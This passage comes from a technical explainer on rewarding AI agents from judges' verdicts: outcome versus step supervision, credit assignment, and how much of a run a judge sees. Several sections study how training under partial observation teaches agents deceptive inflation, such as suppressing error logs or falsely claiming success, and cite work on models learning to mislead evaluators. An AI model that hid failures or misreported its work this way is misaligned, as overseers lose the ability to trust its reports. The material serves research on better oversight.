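Actions that look better in light of the feedback get more credit if the attempt went well, and actions that look worse get more blame if it went badly. In the refund case, a diagnosis such as "paid before checking eligibility" should make the payment look worse, so that it gets more of the blame. The method caps these adjustments and reduces them as training proceeds. The reward still determines whether the adjusted update encourages or discourages an attempt, though a smaller part of the training also teaches the agent to imitate the teacher's choice of actions.

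The feedback is normally the environment's immediate response to each action. In one experiment, Li and colleagues replaced it with a short diagnosis that another LLM wrote after reading the run. They tested this on household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) and on a simulated shopping site (WebShop).

| Feedback to the teacher | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| None (reward only) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
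| Immediate response to each action | 90.0% | 80.1% |
| Everything that followed the action | 83.1% | 76.6% |
| Diagnosis by Kimi-K2.6 | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Diagnosis by Kimi-K2.6, with a successful run for comparison | 89.4% | 81.8% |
| Diagnosis by Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 69.2% |

Showing the teacher Kimi-K2.6's diagnoses worked better than showing it the rest of the run, probably because the diagnoses pointed to the step that mattered. They were not clearly better than the immediate response, which is also short and concerns a single action.

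Diagnoses by Qwen2.5-7B helped much less. Li and colleagues think this is mainly because the model could read only 32,000 tokens, compared with 256,000 for Kimi-K2.6, so it may have missed parts of the long shopping runs. But Kimi-K2.6 is also far more capable, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Qwen2.5-7B's diagnoses barely helped on the household tasks, where the observations are short, so the token limit is unlikely to be the only reason.

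## What training learns from judgments based on summaries

Suppose the refund shop trains its agent on verdicts from a judge who sees only "refund paid" or "escalated". As before, a checked refund is worth 1, an unchecked one −1 and an escalation 0.5, and the judge believes the agent checked 90% of its refunds. The judge then values every refund at 0.8, and a reward model that fits the verdicts learns the same value for checked and unchecked refunds.

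Suppose also that 5% of customers are ineligible. An agent that always checks will escalate their cases, so its runs look worth 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.785 on average. An agent that pays everyone without checking looks worth 0.8, so training favours it. But the true value of its runs is −1, while the true average for the agent that checks is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975.

Lang and colleagues, whose belief matrix B produced the value of 0.8, worked out what ordinary RLHF learns from such a judge. Suppose every run has one fixed view and the learner assumes that the judge saw the whole run. With unlimited comparisons, the learner then recovers the apparent return instead of the true return G:

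G_obs(τ) = (B·G)(φ(τ)), up to a constant

The apparent return of a trajectory τ is the value that the judge assigns to the summary of τ. The agent then learns the policy with the highest average apparent return.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A judge can overrate a run or underrate it, and Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately:

E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))
E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

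For a policy π, E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over its runs. J(π) is its average true return and J_obs(π) its average apparent return. Two definitions then compare π with a reference policy, in this case the one that is truly best:

- π shows deceptive inflation if its E⁺ and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. It looks better, and the judge overrates it more.
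- π shows overjustification if its E⁻ and its J are both lower than the reference policy's. The judge underrates it less, but it does worse work.

Neither definition requires an intention to mislead. Lang and colleagues use the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week to explain why giving the judge more information can be bad. The student could report last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on next steps. Reporting for the full hour would leave the adviser better informed but waste most of the meeting.

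Their theorem compares a truly best policy that does not look best to the judge with a worse policy that does. If a given run always produces the same view for the judge, the worse policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

The reason is short. For every run, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, so for every policy

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. Because this difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, the policy must also have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ with a lower J is called overjustification.

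In the shop, the judge overrates the agent that never checks by 1.8 per run and underrates the careful agent by 0.19. The agent that never checks meets both definitions even though it hasn't justified anything, so the name "overjustification" doesn't fit every case that meets its definition.

If all customers were eligible, both agents would appear to be worth 0.8. The theorem would not apply, but training would still not favour the checks, and any small saving from skipping them could lead the agent to skip them. The theorem extends to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains an agent on comparisons without a separate reward model.

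### Hidden errors and flooded logs

Lang and colleagues calculated when each failure occurs in the two software examples described earlier. In the CUDA example, the agent has installed the graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can now stop, try to install CUDA with a normal log, or try with error messages suppressed. Success adds 10. Failure subtracts 5, or 5 + r if the agent hides it. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped or hidden a failure, and the judge gives the hidden failure a probability of h.

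If the installation succeeds with probability p, trying is worthwhile when 10p > 5(1 − p), that is, when p is above 1/3. The two ways of trying look equally good to the judge when they succeed, so only failures separate them. A visible failure costs the agent 5 in the judge's estimate, while a silent log costs h(5 + r). Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors whenever

h < 5 / (5 + r)

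With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6. If a log mentions no failure and the judge is only 80% sure that one occurred, the judge's remaining doubt still leads it to slightly prefer that log to one that admits an error, so training teaches the agent to conceal failures.

If p is below 1/3, the agent should stop after the drivers, but as long as success is possible, it won't learn to stop, however suspicious the judge is. Stopping always produces the suspicious log, while a hidden attempt produces either the same log or a visible success. If h is above the threshold, the agent learns overjustification, making a logged attempt that will probably fail but will show the judge that it hid nothing.

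In the NumPy example, the agent has installed Python. It can stop, install NumPy quietly so that the log shows only errors, or install it with a long log that the user would rather not see. Success is worth 5, failure costs 1 and the long log costs r when the installation succeeds. If the log mentions only Python, the judge gives a probability of q to a silent success. Stopping therefore looks worth 5q. Installing with the long log is worth p(5 − r) − (1 − p), and the judge values it correctly. Training teaches the agent to stop if

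q > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

and to use the long log if q is lower. With r = 1 and p = 0.5, the threshold is 0.3. A trusting judge teaches the agent to skip NumPy, and a distrustful one teaches it to flood the log. No value of q teaches it to install NumPy quietly, although that is the best policy here. A quiet attempt either produces the same log as stopping or reveals a failure.

In the four simulations mentioned earlier, which all used r = 1, the agents learned the following.

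| Task and chance of success | Judge's belief about a silent log | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF learned to | Learner that knew the beliefs learned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install with normal log | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop after drivers | Install with normal log | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Install quietly | Stop after Python | Install quietly |
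| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Install quietly | Use the long log | Install quietly |

The success in the second row was probably luck, so only the NumPy results are clear evidence for modelling the judge's beliefs. When Lang and colleagues varied the penalties and beliefs under ordinary RLHF, the CUDA agent switched policies exactly where the formula predicted, and the NumPy agent did too, with four exceptions. These results confirm the algebra for a judge built to fit the model. For evidence from real language models, they cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), among other work on agents that learned to deceive evaluators who had a partial view or limited time.

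### Dividing one verdict among many steps

A judge who sees full runs and values them correctly would avoid these failures, but a single verdict on a whole run still doesn't show which steps led to it. Working this out is called credit assignment.

Suppose the true values are again 1 for V, C and A and 2 for R, and that every run in the data is V C R A, which the judge correctly values at 5. A reward model that gives nothing for the checks, 4 for the payment and 1 for the reply also gives this run a total of 5, so it fits the data perfectly. But an agent trained on it has no reason to check anything, because R A also earns 5.

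More varied runs help. If the data also include V R A, worth 4, and R A, worth 3, the learner can work out that each check is worth 1. But the data still determine only the combined value of the payment and the reply, which is 3, because neither ever occurs without the other. The learner might assign 0 to the payment and 3 to the reply. Its totals would be right for every run the judge has seen, but an agent could score higher by replying twice and never paying.

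Language models usually learn from whole-run labels in a similarly crude way. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on mathematics solutions, each labelled correct or incorrect as a whole. Every token of a solution had the same target, so nine good steps before a mistake were labelled incorrect too. Over many solutions, the model can learn which steps tend to come before a wrong answer. But on a problem where 95% of attempts fail, learning that another attempt failed gives only 0.07 bits of information, and none about where the mistake was.

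### Step labels in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision for language models, using primary-school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. In the outcome version, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated these steps. In the process version, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

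| | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Faulty reasoning among right answers | 19.8% | 11.4% |

A developer who looked only at final answers would have seen almost no difference between outcome and process supervision. In one solution, the outcome-trained model correctly calculated how many face masks a man uses but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". However, the figures for faulty reasoning are rough, ranging from 8% to 32% for outcome supervision and from 5% to 18% for process supervision, depending on whether one or both raters had to object.

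Uesato and colleagues also found that a reward model can sometimes learn to judge individual steps from labels of final answers alone. They trained one to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than calculating the answer. When they trained the solver on this reward model's scores instead of directly on final answers, the share of right answers reached through faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

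They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In the refund shop, skipping the eligibility check still gives the right result 95% of the time, so a reward model trained on results there would be far less likely to learn that the check matters.

A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems, a stronger model based on GPT-4, and many more labels. People marked about 800,000 individual steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers then used reward models to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. The process-supervised model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, its choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

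Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the two large reward models had very different training data, so they ran a smaller experiment that applied both kinds of supervision to the same solutions. A large reward model stood in for human labellers, and process supervision did better at every amount of data. They think the 2022 study found similar error rates because it had few step labels. Their results also suggest that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. They did not train the solver with reinforcement learning, so the study shows which reward model picks better answers but doesn't test which one produces a better agent.

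*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage for agents that use tools. Its 485 tasks require several dependent calls to tools such as a search engine or a calculator. Process-supervised reward models ranked a correct run first more often than outcome-supervised ones, by 19% on runs from a base model and 11% on runs from a fine-tuned one. A language model, rather than people, produced the training labels.

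### When whole-run labels are nearly as good

These experiments show that step labels often help in practice, but they do not rule out that whole-run labels contain the necessary information. A theoretical result suggests that whole-run labels often do.

Learning is difficult because a trained agent produces different runs from those in the data. Suppose the old agent made each of 20 choices by tossing a coin, and the new agent always takes the first option. Each of the new agent's choices is only twice as likely as it was under the old agent, but the whole run is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. If the amount of data needed depended on the ratio for whole runs, learning from total scores would be hopeless for long tasks.

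Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the ratio for single steps is enough. Their learner sees complete runs, each with its true total reward, and chooses the step rewards whose sums best fit these totals. For any new policy, the error in its estimated average return is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

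Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of runs in the data and N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The true total of every run lies between 0 and 1, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. C, which is 2 in the example, is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the old one take any action in any state. For a fixed C, the number of runs needed grows at most roughly as the cube of H, which is far slower than exponential growth, so a task ten times as long may need about a thousand times as many runs.

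Errors in the step rewards can cancel out in the total, but the proof limits this by using states that many runs pass through. Runs reach such a state by different routes and continue in different ways, and what happens afterwards doesn't depend on the route. Errors before the state therefore can't consistently cancel varying errors after it. If the totals are accurate for nearly all of these runs, the errors before the state must add up to almost the same amount every time, and so must the errors after it.

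This also explains what went wrong with the agent that replied twice. No run in the data contained a second reply, so C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

Jia and colleagues extended the result to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. For these comparisons, the bound also grows exponentially with the range of possible returns. If one run is far better than another, the judge picks it almost every time, so the verdicts contain little information about the size of the gap.

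According to the paper's analysis of DPO, the advantage shrinks for language models. A language model writes one token at a time, and its state is the entire text so far. Different histories therefore never lead to the same state, so the ratio for single steps becomes as large as the ratio for whole runs. The same is largely true of an agent that bases each action on its full transcript.

Developers who can restart a run from the middle can collect new data to estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better the expected result is after that action than after the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. Jia and colleagues proved that advantages, measured under any policy, can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. Using the expected result itself as the step reward can lead to a worse policy, because the sum of these rewards counts the same final success again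 at every step.

They conclude that any gap between the two kinds of supervision in experiments probably comes from the algorithms, not from missing information in the labels. They cite 2025 work on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned largely from whether its final answers were right, as evidence that outcomes can be enough in practice.

### Why early steps are hard to judge from the result

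Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a much less optimistic conclusion for long chains. If each step has a 2.5% chance of switching a run between on track and off track, then the earlier the step, the less we can infer from the result about whether the run was on track at that point.

Emadi measures this with the χ² divergence, which is larger when two possibilities are easier to tell apart. Let Δ² be the divergence between a good and a bad version of a step immediately afterwards. Every further step multiplies it by at most η, which is (1 − 2 × 0.025)² ≈ 0.9 in the example. To tell the two versions apart from the results alone, d steps later, with a total error of at most ε, one needs

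n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^d Δ²)

runs, as long as η^d Δ² is at most 1. The number grows exponentially with d. Solving for d gives the critical horizon, roughly ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η), beyond which n runs are not enough. With a million runs, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, the horizon is about 110 steps. With η = 0.7, it is about 32. Doubling the number of runs when η = 0.9 extends it by fewer than seven steps.

Continuing many times from the same point has limited benefit because the continuations tend to share mistakes. If their results have a correlation of ρ, any number of them provides at most as much information as 1/ρ independent ones. In Emadi's test with a language model on school mathematics, ρ was about 0.49, so even a large set provided only as much information as about two independent continuations.

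Emadi explains that this doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, because the ratio C grows exponentially with length in the processes Emadi studies. Emadi also reports that other researchers have independently found an exponential gap between outcome labels and step labels in certain worst-case environments.

The two results also measure different things. Jia and colleagues bound the error in an agent's average return, while Emadi asks whether a particular step was good. If later steps keep correcting early mistakes, an early mistake is hard to detect partly because it hardly affects the result. A shop that cares only about results then loses little by missing it.

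However, later mistakes can also hide an early one. Suppose a single error ruins a task, 50 steps remain, and the agent gets each right 95% of the time. Even after a perfect start, only about 8% of runs succeed, so most runs fail whether or not they contain an early error. The early error will matter much more once the agent improves at the later steps.

Step labels help in such cases, but adding them up can still give a high score to a run that contains an error. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right averages 99 correct steps in a 100-step run, but if its errors are independent, only 37% of such runs contain no error. Lightman and colleagues instead scored a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct.

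### Accurate labels on full runs

Jia and colleagues, like Emadi, assume that the learner sees every state and action of each run and that the label for the run is accurate. In Jia and colleagues' main result, that label is the exact sum of the true step rewards. In Emadi's model, it is the run's actual success or failure, and only the labels for individual steps are missing. Both papers therefore study coarse labels, and neither shows that a coarse view of the run is harmless.

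In the refund shop, suppose the learner sees the full run, and an accurate judge gives 1 to a checked refund and −1 to an unchecked one. The learner can infer from these two labels that the checks are worth 2, even though the judge doesn't score them separately. A judge who sees only "refund paid" gives 0.8 to both, which implies that the checks are worth nothing. More labels from this judge would only make the learner more confident of that. Labels on single steps would not help either if the person giving them saw only a summary of each step that left out the missing check.

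An experiment by Lightman and colleagues comes close to separating the two problems. They trained small reward models on the same solutions with two kinds of label, each a single verdict on the whole solution. One kind came from checking the final answer, and the other from the large reward model, which had read the steps. The models trained on the second kind were noticeably better. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a check of the answer marks as correct.

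### The case for judging results

Labelling only the results takes much less human work. Uesato and colleagues needed one to four tokens of human-written text per problem for outcome supervision, compared with hundreds for full solutions. Lightman and colleagues could check final answers automatically, so they could train their outcome-supervised model on about ten times as many solutions as people had labelled step by step.

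Results are also harder to fake when someone can check them. A judge who reads an agent's steps may be persuaded by reasoning that only looks sound, and LLM judges often believed agents that falsely reported success. A program that checks the database for the $686 refund is unaffected by how confidently the agent describes it.

Outcome feedback also leaves an agent free to find methods that its judges would not have thought of. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts, which a developer can score by power consumption and area. Judging each design step would take detailed expert knowledge, and experts might mark down an unfamiliar step that leads to a better chip. Jia and colleagues mention AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at Go by maximising a simple reward from the environment.

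An agent trained on results can gain by changing how people measure them. For example, an agent rewarded for total user satisfaction might influence users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues argue that feedback on individual actions removes this incentive, because a later change in the user does not raise the reward for the action that caused it. Their argument holds only if the judge rates each action without regard to its later effects, and their experiments with mathematics problems could not test it. A developer can also penalise such influence when scoring results, but only after noticing it.

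They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists. "Refund paid" is incomplete because it leaves out whether the customer was eligible and whether the money went to the right person. If the shop audited every refund a week later and checked both, the audit would be a much better label. An agent trained on it might even find a quicker way to establish eligibility than the shop's own procedure. A judge of individual steps would probably have marked that quicker way as a violation.

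## How much to show the judge, and what to ask

A shop that can't audit every refund has to rely on a judge who reads some version of the agent's run. The shop can give the judge a fuller version or ask a better question. The question can matter as much as how much of the run the judge sees, and showing more sometimes makes verdicts worse.

### From one screenshot to 48

Wang and colleagues tested their judge on MobileJudgeBench, the set of 931 hand-labelled phone runs introduced earlier. They compared showing it only the last screenshot with showing it up to 48 screenshots and the agent's actions. The fuller view raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain was with GPT-5-mini, from 83.8% to 90.8%.

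A few screenshots provide most of this gain. The GPT-5-mini judge was right 89.6% of the time with eight evenly spaced screenshots, and 89.3% with eight chosen around informative moments, such as when the agent typed text or switched apps.

The researchers also allowed up to 192 screenshots but shrank them to keep within the same pixel budget. Accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower than with 48. It is more likely that the smaller images were hard to read than that too many pictures distracted the judge. Only 12 of the 931 runs contain more than 48 screenshots, so in nearly every run the judge saw the same moments in both tests.

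These figures measure only whether the agent succeeded. The judge's instructions were to consider whether the agent had reached its goal, "not the path taken", and to count a corrected mistake as a success, so a refund agent that paid first and checked afterwards would pass no matter how many screenshots the judge saw.

Judges also don't always use the screenshots they have. Wang and colleagues collected 48 runs that at least four of five other judge designs got wrong. All five designs were based on GPT-5-mini. In 12 of the runs, the main problem was that judges relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. Two of the five designs had access to earlier screenshots, so at least one of those two was wrong each time. In another seven runs, the agent's change wasn't visible on the screen.

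A judge that is a few percentage points more accurate may train a better agent. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent on verdicts from the 48-screenshot judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, which was right 92.2% of the time on runs from the same benchmark, the agent reached a success rate of 45.4% on an easy set of tasks. With two other models, each right 88.8% of the time, it reached 42.6% and 39.9%. But all three models judged runs from the same 48-screenshot view, so the experiment doesn't show that a fuller view would produce a similar improvement.

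### Side effects and repetition

Lù and colleagues also asked judges about side effects and repetition in AgentRewardBench, their collection of 1,302 web-agent runs. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. The researchers always gave it the agent's actions and reasoning, but varied what they showed it of the final page. Precision is the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that were correct, and recall is the share of relevant runs that it found.

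| View of the final page | Success: precision | Success: recall | Side effects: recall | Repetition: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% | 76.4% | 59.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 31.9% | 18.5% |
| Text version | 61.5% | 86.1% | 70.8% | 46.4% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 31.9% | 16.8% |

Adding a screenshot of the final page made the judge slightly better at telling whether a run had succeeded. But it then found less than a third as many repetitive runs, even though it still had the list of actions that showed the repetition. It may have applied a stricter standard rather than overlooked the repetition, since 92% of its repetition flags were correct with the screenshot and 78% without. For side effects, about 13 of every 14 flags were false alarms whatever the judge was shown, so none of these views produced labels that a developer could safely train on.

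A written description of a screenshot can be nearly as useful for judging success as the screenshot itself. One older judge design had a precision of 67.6% with the final screenshot and 67.7% with another model's description of it. Summaries of how the page changed did worse. The NNetNav judge, which reads such summaries, had a precision of 52.5%, while Lù and colleagues' own judge reached 67.7% using the same model and the text of the final page. The two judges also had different instructions and rating scales, so what they were shown may not explain the whole gap.

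Showing the judge the agent's reasoning is risky if the judge can't check it. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this.

### Two questions about the same step

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied how much the judge saw separately from what it was asked. They tested decision models, which answer with a choice or a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. Their main model, JEV, scored individual actions in ALFWorld's text-based household tasks. It saw either the whole run or only the part up to the action, with no label for the outcome.

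One question was how likely the agent was to complete the task after taking the action. The other was "Did the target action make a useful contribution toward completing the goal?", with a reminder that later failure doesn't cancel earlier progress and later success doesn't justify a detour.

The researchers compared the scores for actions that achieved a subgoal with those for actions that changed nothing, using 462 runs that contained both. When JEV saw the whole run and predicted success, the useful actions scored only 0.05 higher within a run. When it judged whether each action had helped, the gap was 0.36. The other five models also separated useful from useless actions better when asked whether each action had helped.

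A judge's forecast of how a run will end, made partway through, can rise after a good action and fall after a bad one. But once the judge can see the ending, the forecast is nearly the same for every action.

Showing the whole run helped when the question was about the action's contribution. In one task, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the cold mug in first, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. Given only the run so far, JEV scored putting the cold mug in the cabinet at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. Given the whole run, it scored them at 0.60 and 0.76.

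Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their baseline method, GRPO, gives every step of an attempt the same credit A. They adjusted the credit for each action:

A + 0.5 × (s − s̄)

Here s is JEV's score for the action and s̄ is the average score over all attempts at that task. If the average is 0.46, an action with a score of 0.76 gets an extra 0.15.

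| JEV's view | Question | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | None (result only) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Run up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Run up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole run | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

In ALFWorld, showing the judge the whole run and asking the wrong question gave worse results than not using JEV. When the judge saw only part of the run, the choice of question made little difference. These numbers are fairly rough. The result-only figures come from another paper, and the averages cover three rounds of testing, not separately trained agents, so luck in training could explain the smaller gaps. Runs lasted at most 30 actions, which is short for an agent today.

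Asking about progress also isn't enough for the refund shop, because paying a customer advances the goal of a refund whether or not the agent has checked eligibility. Until it was instructed to check each step, Mohammadi's judge mostly missed that the agent hadn't read the refund policy. A judge of refunds likewise needs a question that mentions the rules.

Another option is to have raters mark moments within a single run instead of comparing whole runs. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) did this in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using five-minute episodes in which people gave instructions to an agent in a simulated house. Two such episodes can differ so much that people find it hard to say which is better. Raters instead watched one episode and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake, about 14 per episode.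 If a rater marked progress between two moments, the reward model treated the later moment as preferred, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The resulting agent succeeded more often than one that had only imitated people, but the team did not test the method against comparisons of whole episodes.

### The case for showing less

Blackwell's theorem implies that seeing more of an agent's behaviour can't make an ideal judge's decisions worse. Arguments for showing the judge less therefore depend either on the judge's mistakes or on how the agent responds to being judged.

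The most practical argument for summarising is that long records overload judges. It assumes that the judge can't find the relevant parts and that whoever writes the summary can. Several results support the first assumption, including the sharp drop in accuracy on inputs above 32,000 tokens described earlier. The second is doubtful if the summariser is a similar model, because it has to read the same long record. Overload also doesn't justify withholding the record, because a developer can instead divide it into parts, or give the judge a short overview and let it open individual steps.

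Judges may count badly even when nothing is missing from the record. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026), language models compared pairs of runs by an agent on a 10-by-10 grid, where the better run was the one that spent more steps on a goal square. Four Qwen2.5 models did poorly, mainly because they miscounted the visits. GPT-4.1 judged all 100 test pairs correctly. In one sample response, ChatGPT wrote a short program that counted 68 visits in one run and 71 in the other.

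In this game, unlike in the refund shop, a run's value is nearly a plain count, so a tally would be enough. For other tasks, it makes sense to have code do the counting and give the judge both the totals and the events.

A different argument comes from economics. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that people who want to look competent may ignore what they know if others can see their decisions. To adapt the paper's example to refunds, suppose half of all requests are fraudulent and an agent can pay or refuse each one. A capable agent suspects every fraudulent request and half of the honest ones, while a weak agent suspects a random half of all requests. Half of all agents are capable, no agent knows which kind it is, and each cares only about looking capable.

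Suppose the judge expects the agent to refuse suspicious requests and sees both the agent's decision and whether the request was fraudulent. The judge then gives the following probabilities that the agent is capable.

| | Fraudulent request | Honest request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refuses | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Agent pays | 0 | 1/2 |

Refusing never looks worse than paying and sometimes looks better, so an agent that wants to look capable refuses everyone. It is right half the time, and the judge can no longer learn anything about its ability from its decisions. If the judge learns only whether the decision was right, the agent looks best when it follows its impression. It is then right 5/8 of the time, and the judge can raise the probability that it is capable to 3/5 after a right decision and lower it to 1/3 after a wrong one.

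The argument assumes that the agent's reward is its reputation, that the agent knows something the judge can't see, and that the judge learns whether the decision was right. It also assumes nobody can fix in advance how the reward will depend on what the judge sees. Prat contrasts this with Bengt Holmström's 1979 work, in which pay can depend on whatever the employer observes and more information never hurts.

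A developer who trains an agent is often closer to Holmström's case, because they can decide in advance to reward right decisions and ignore how often the agent refuses. The full record also contains much of what the agent knew. If the judge can see that nothing about a request was suspicious, the agent can no longer look clever by refusing it. The concern is stronger when the judge sees the agents' decisions but not their evidence, and only says which agent seems more competent.

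Prat's argument doesn't support the summary "refund paid" either, because that summary reveals the agent's decision and hides whether it was right, while Prat recommends the reverse. *Motivating Careerists* (Liu, 2020) studies officials who choose a policy and then have to carry it out. In that model, people who see the choice but not its result are always worst off. Seeing the result but not the effort can be better or worse than seeing everything. It can be better because an official who visibly works hard may keep the job even after failing, which weakens the incentive to succeed.

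### Facts that are not in the record

Even a judge who reads the whole record accurately can miss a violation if the record lacks the deciding fact. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a case in which a user asks an assistant to share a folder of onboarding documents with a new engineer. One file has the harmless title "Team Reference Sheet" but contains pay guidance that only managers and human resources may see. Nothing the assistant reads reveals this, so it shares the file.

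Wu and Gong built 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 safe ones, and tested five models. Each model broke the rules in 54 to 59 of the risky cases. A simple filter that looked only at content classified 68.8% of the runs correctly. A checker that also had a database of people, documents and permissions classified 93.0% correctly. Wu and Gong acknowledge that these conditions favoured the checker, because they wrote both the cases and its rules.

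The refund shop could have the same problem. If the shop's rules require employees' refunds to go to a manager and this customer is an employee, V C R A looks faultless but breaks the rules. The judge would need both the rule and the staff list to notice.

A judge with tools can look up such facts. For *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 agent runs covering web searches, file and database work, and office software. For the last two kinds, they restored the environment to the state the agent had left it in, so that the judge could open files, query the database or click through the program. They scored judges by F1, the combination of precision and recall explained earlier.

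| Judge | F1 from reading only | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (low reasoning effort) | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

Giving the judge more steps to investigate also helped, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than every judge that only read the runs, including Gemini 3 Pro. But the gain depended heavily on the kind of work. For GPT-5 mini, it was 31 points on presentations and only 2 on one type of database.

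A judge who can inspect the environment still needs the record of what the agent did. Querying the order database can show that the customer was eligible, but not whether the agent had that information before it paid. Shi and colleagues tested whether agents had done their tasks correctly, so their results don't show how often a judge would think to look up a staff list.

### A summary for the refund agent

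The shop can apply these findings together in a summary that a program writes mostly from the log. Suppose the agent again cancels the eligibility check when an impatient customer complains. It refunds $90 and writes that the order "qualified for a refund". The judge would get this summary:

| Part of the summary | Content | Steps in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Tally | Identity checks: 1 completed. Eligibility checks: 1 started, 0 completed. Payments: 1 attempted, 1 completed | 2, 4, 6, 7 |
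| Amounts | Order $90, paid $90 | 3, 7 |
| Key events in order | Identity verified; eligibility check started; customer complains; check cancelled; payment; reply | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Skipped check | Paid without an eligibility result. About 5% of customers are ineligible, and a wrong refund costs $200 | 6, 7 |
| Claim in the reply | "qualified for a refund": no support found | 8 |

Code produces the first four parts, so the judge doesn't have to count anything or work out the order of events. The tally separates started checks from completed ones, and attempted payments from completed ones, because an abandoned check or a blocked overpayment would otherwise not show up. A model has to find the claims in the reply, and it can miss some or fail to find their support. The step numbers therefore link to the original messages and tool results, which the judge can open.

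The summary doesn't mention whether this customer turned out to be eligible. The shop can find out later and record it separately, so that the outcome doesn't bias the judge. The judge can still look up facts that are relevant to the rules, such as whether the customer is an employee.

The shop should then ask the judge two narrow questions, whether the agent had a good reason to pay without the result and whether everything in the reply is true. After those, it should ask the general question of which run handled the request better under the shop's rules. If a judge answers only the general question, a polite reply may outweigh a skipped check without anyone noticing.

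### Measuring how many verdicts the summary changes

Nobody can be sure in advance that this summary contains everything that matters, but the shop can measure how often it changes a verdict. Suppose the judge compares 10,000 pairs of runs using summaries. The shop draws 400 pairs at random, and the same judge compares them again using the full records, without seeing the earlier verdicts. If 48 verdicts change, the estimated rate is 48 / 400 = 12%. Its standard error is

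√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.016

so the true rate is probably between 9% and 15%. The summaries and the full records would then lead to different verdicts on roughly 1,200 of the 10,000 pairs.

Some of these verdicts would have changed anyway. When Wang and colleagues ran their judge three times on the same 100 runs, its verdict varied on six of them with GPT-5-mini and on four with Gemini 3 Flash. The shop can correct for this by having the judge repeat both comparisons. For one pair, let p be the probability that the judge prefers the first run from the summaries, and q the probability from the full records. Two independent verdicts differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) if they come from different views, with probability 2p(1 − p) if both come from summaries, and with probability 2q(1 − q) if both come from full records. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives

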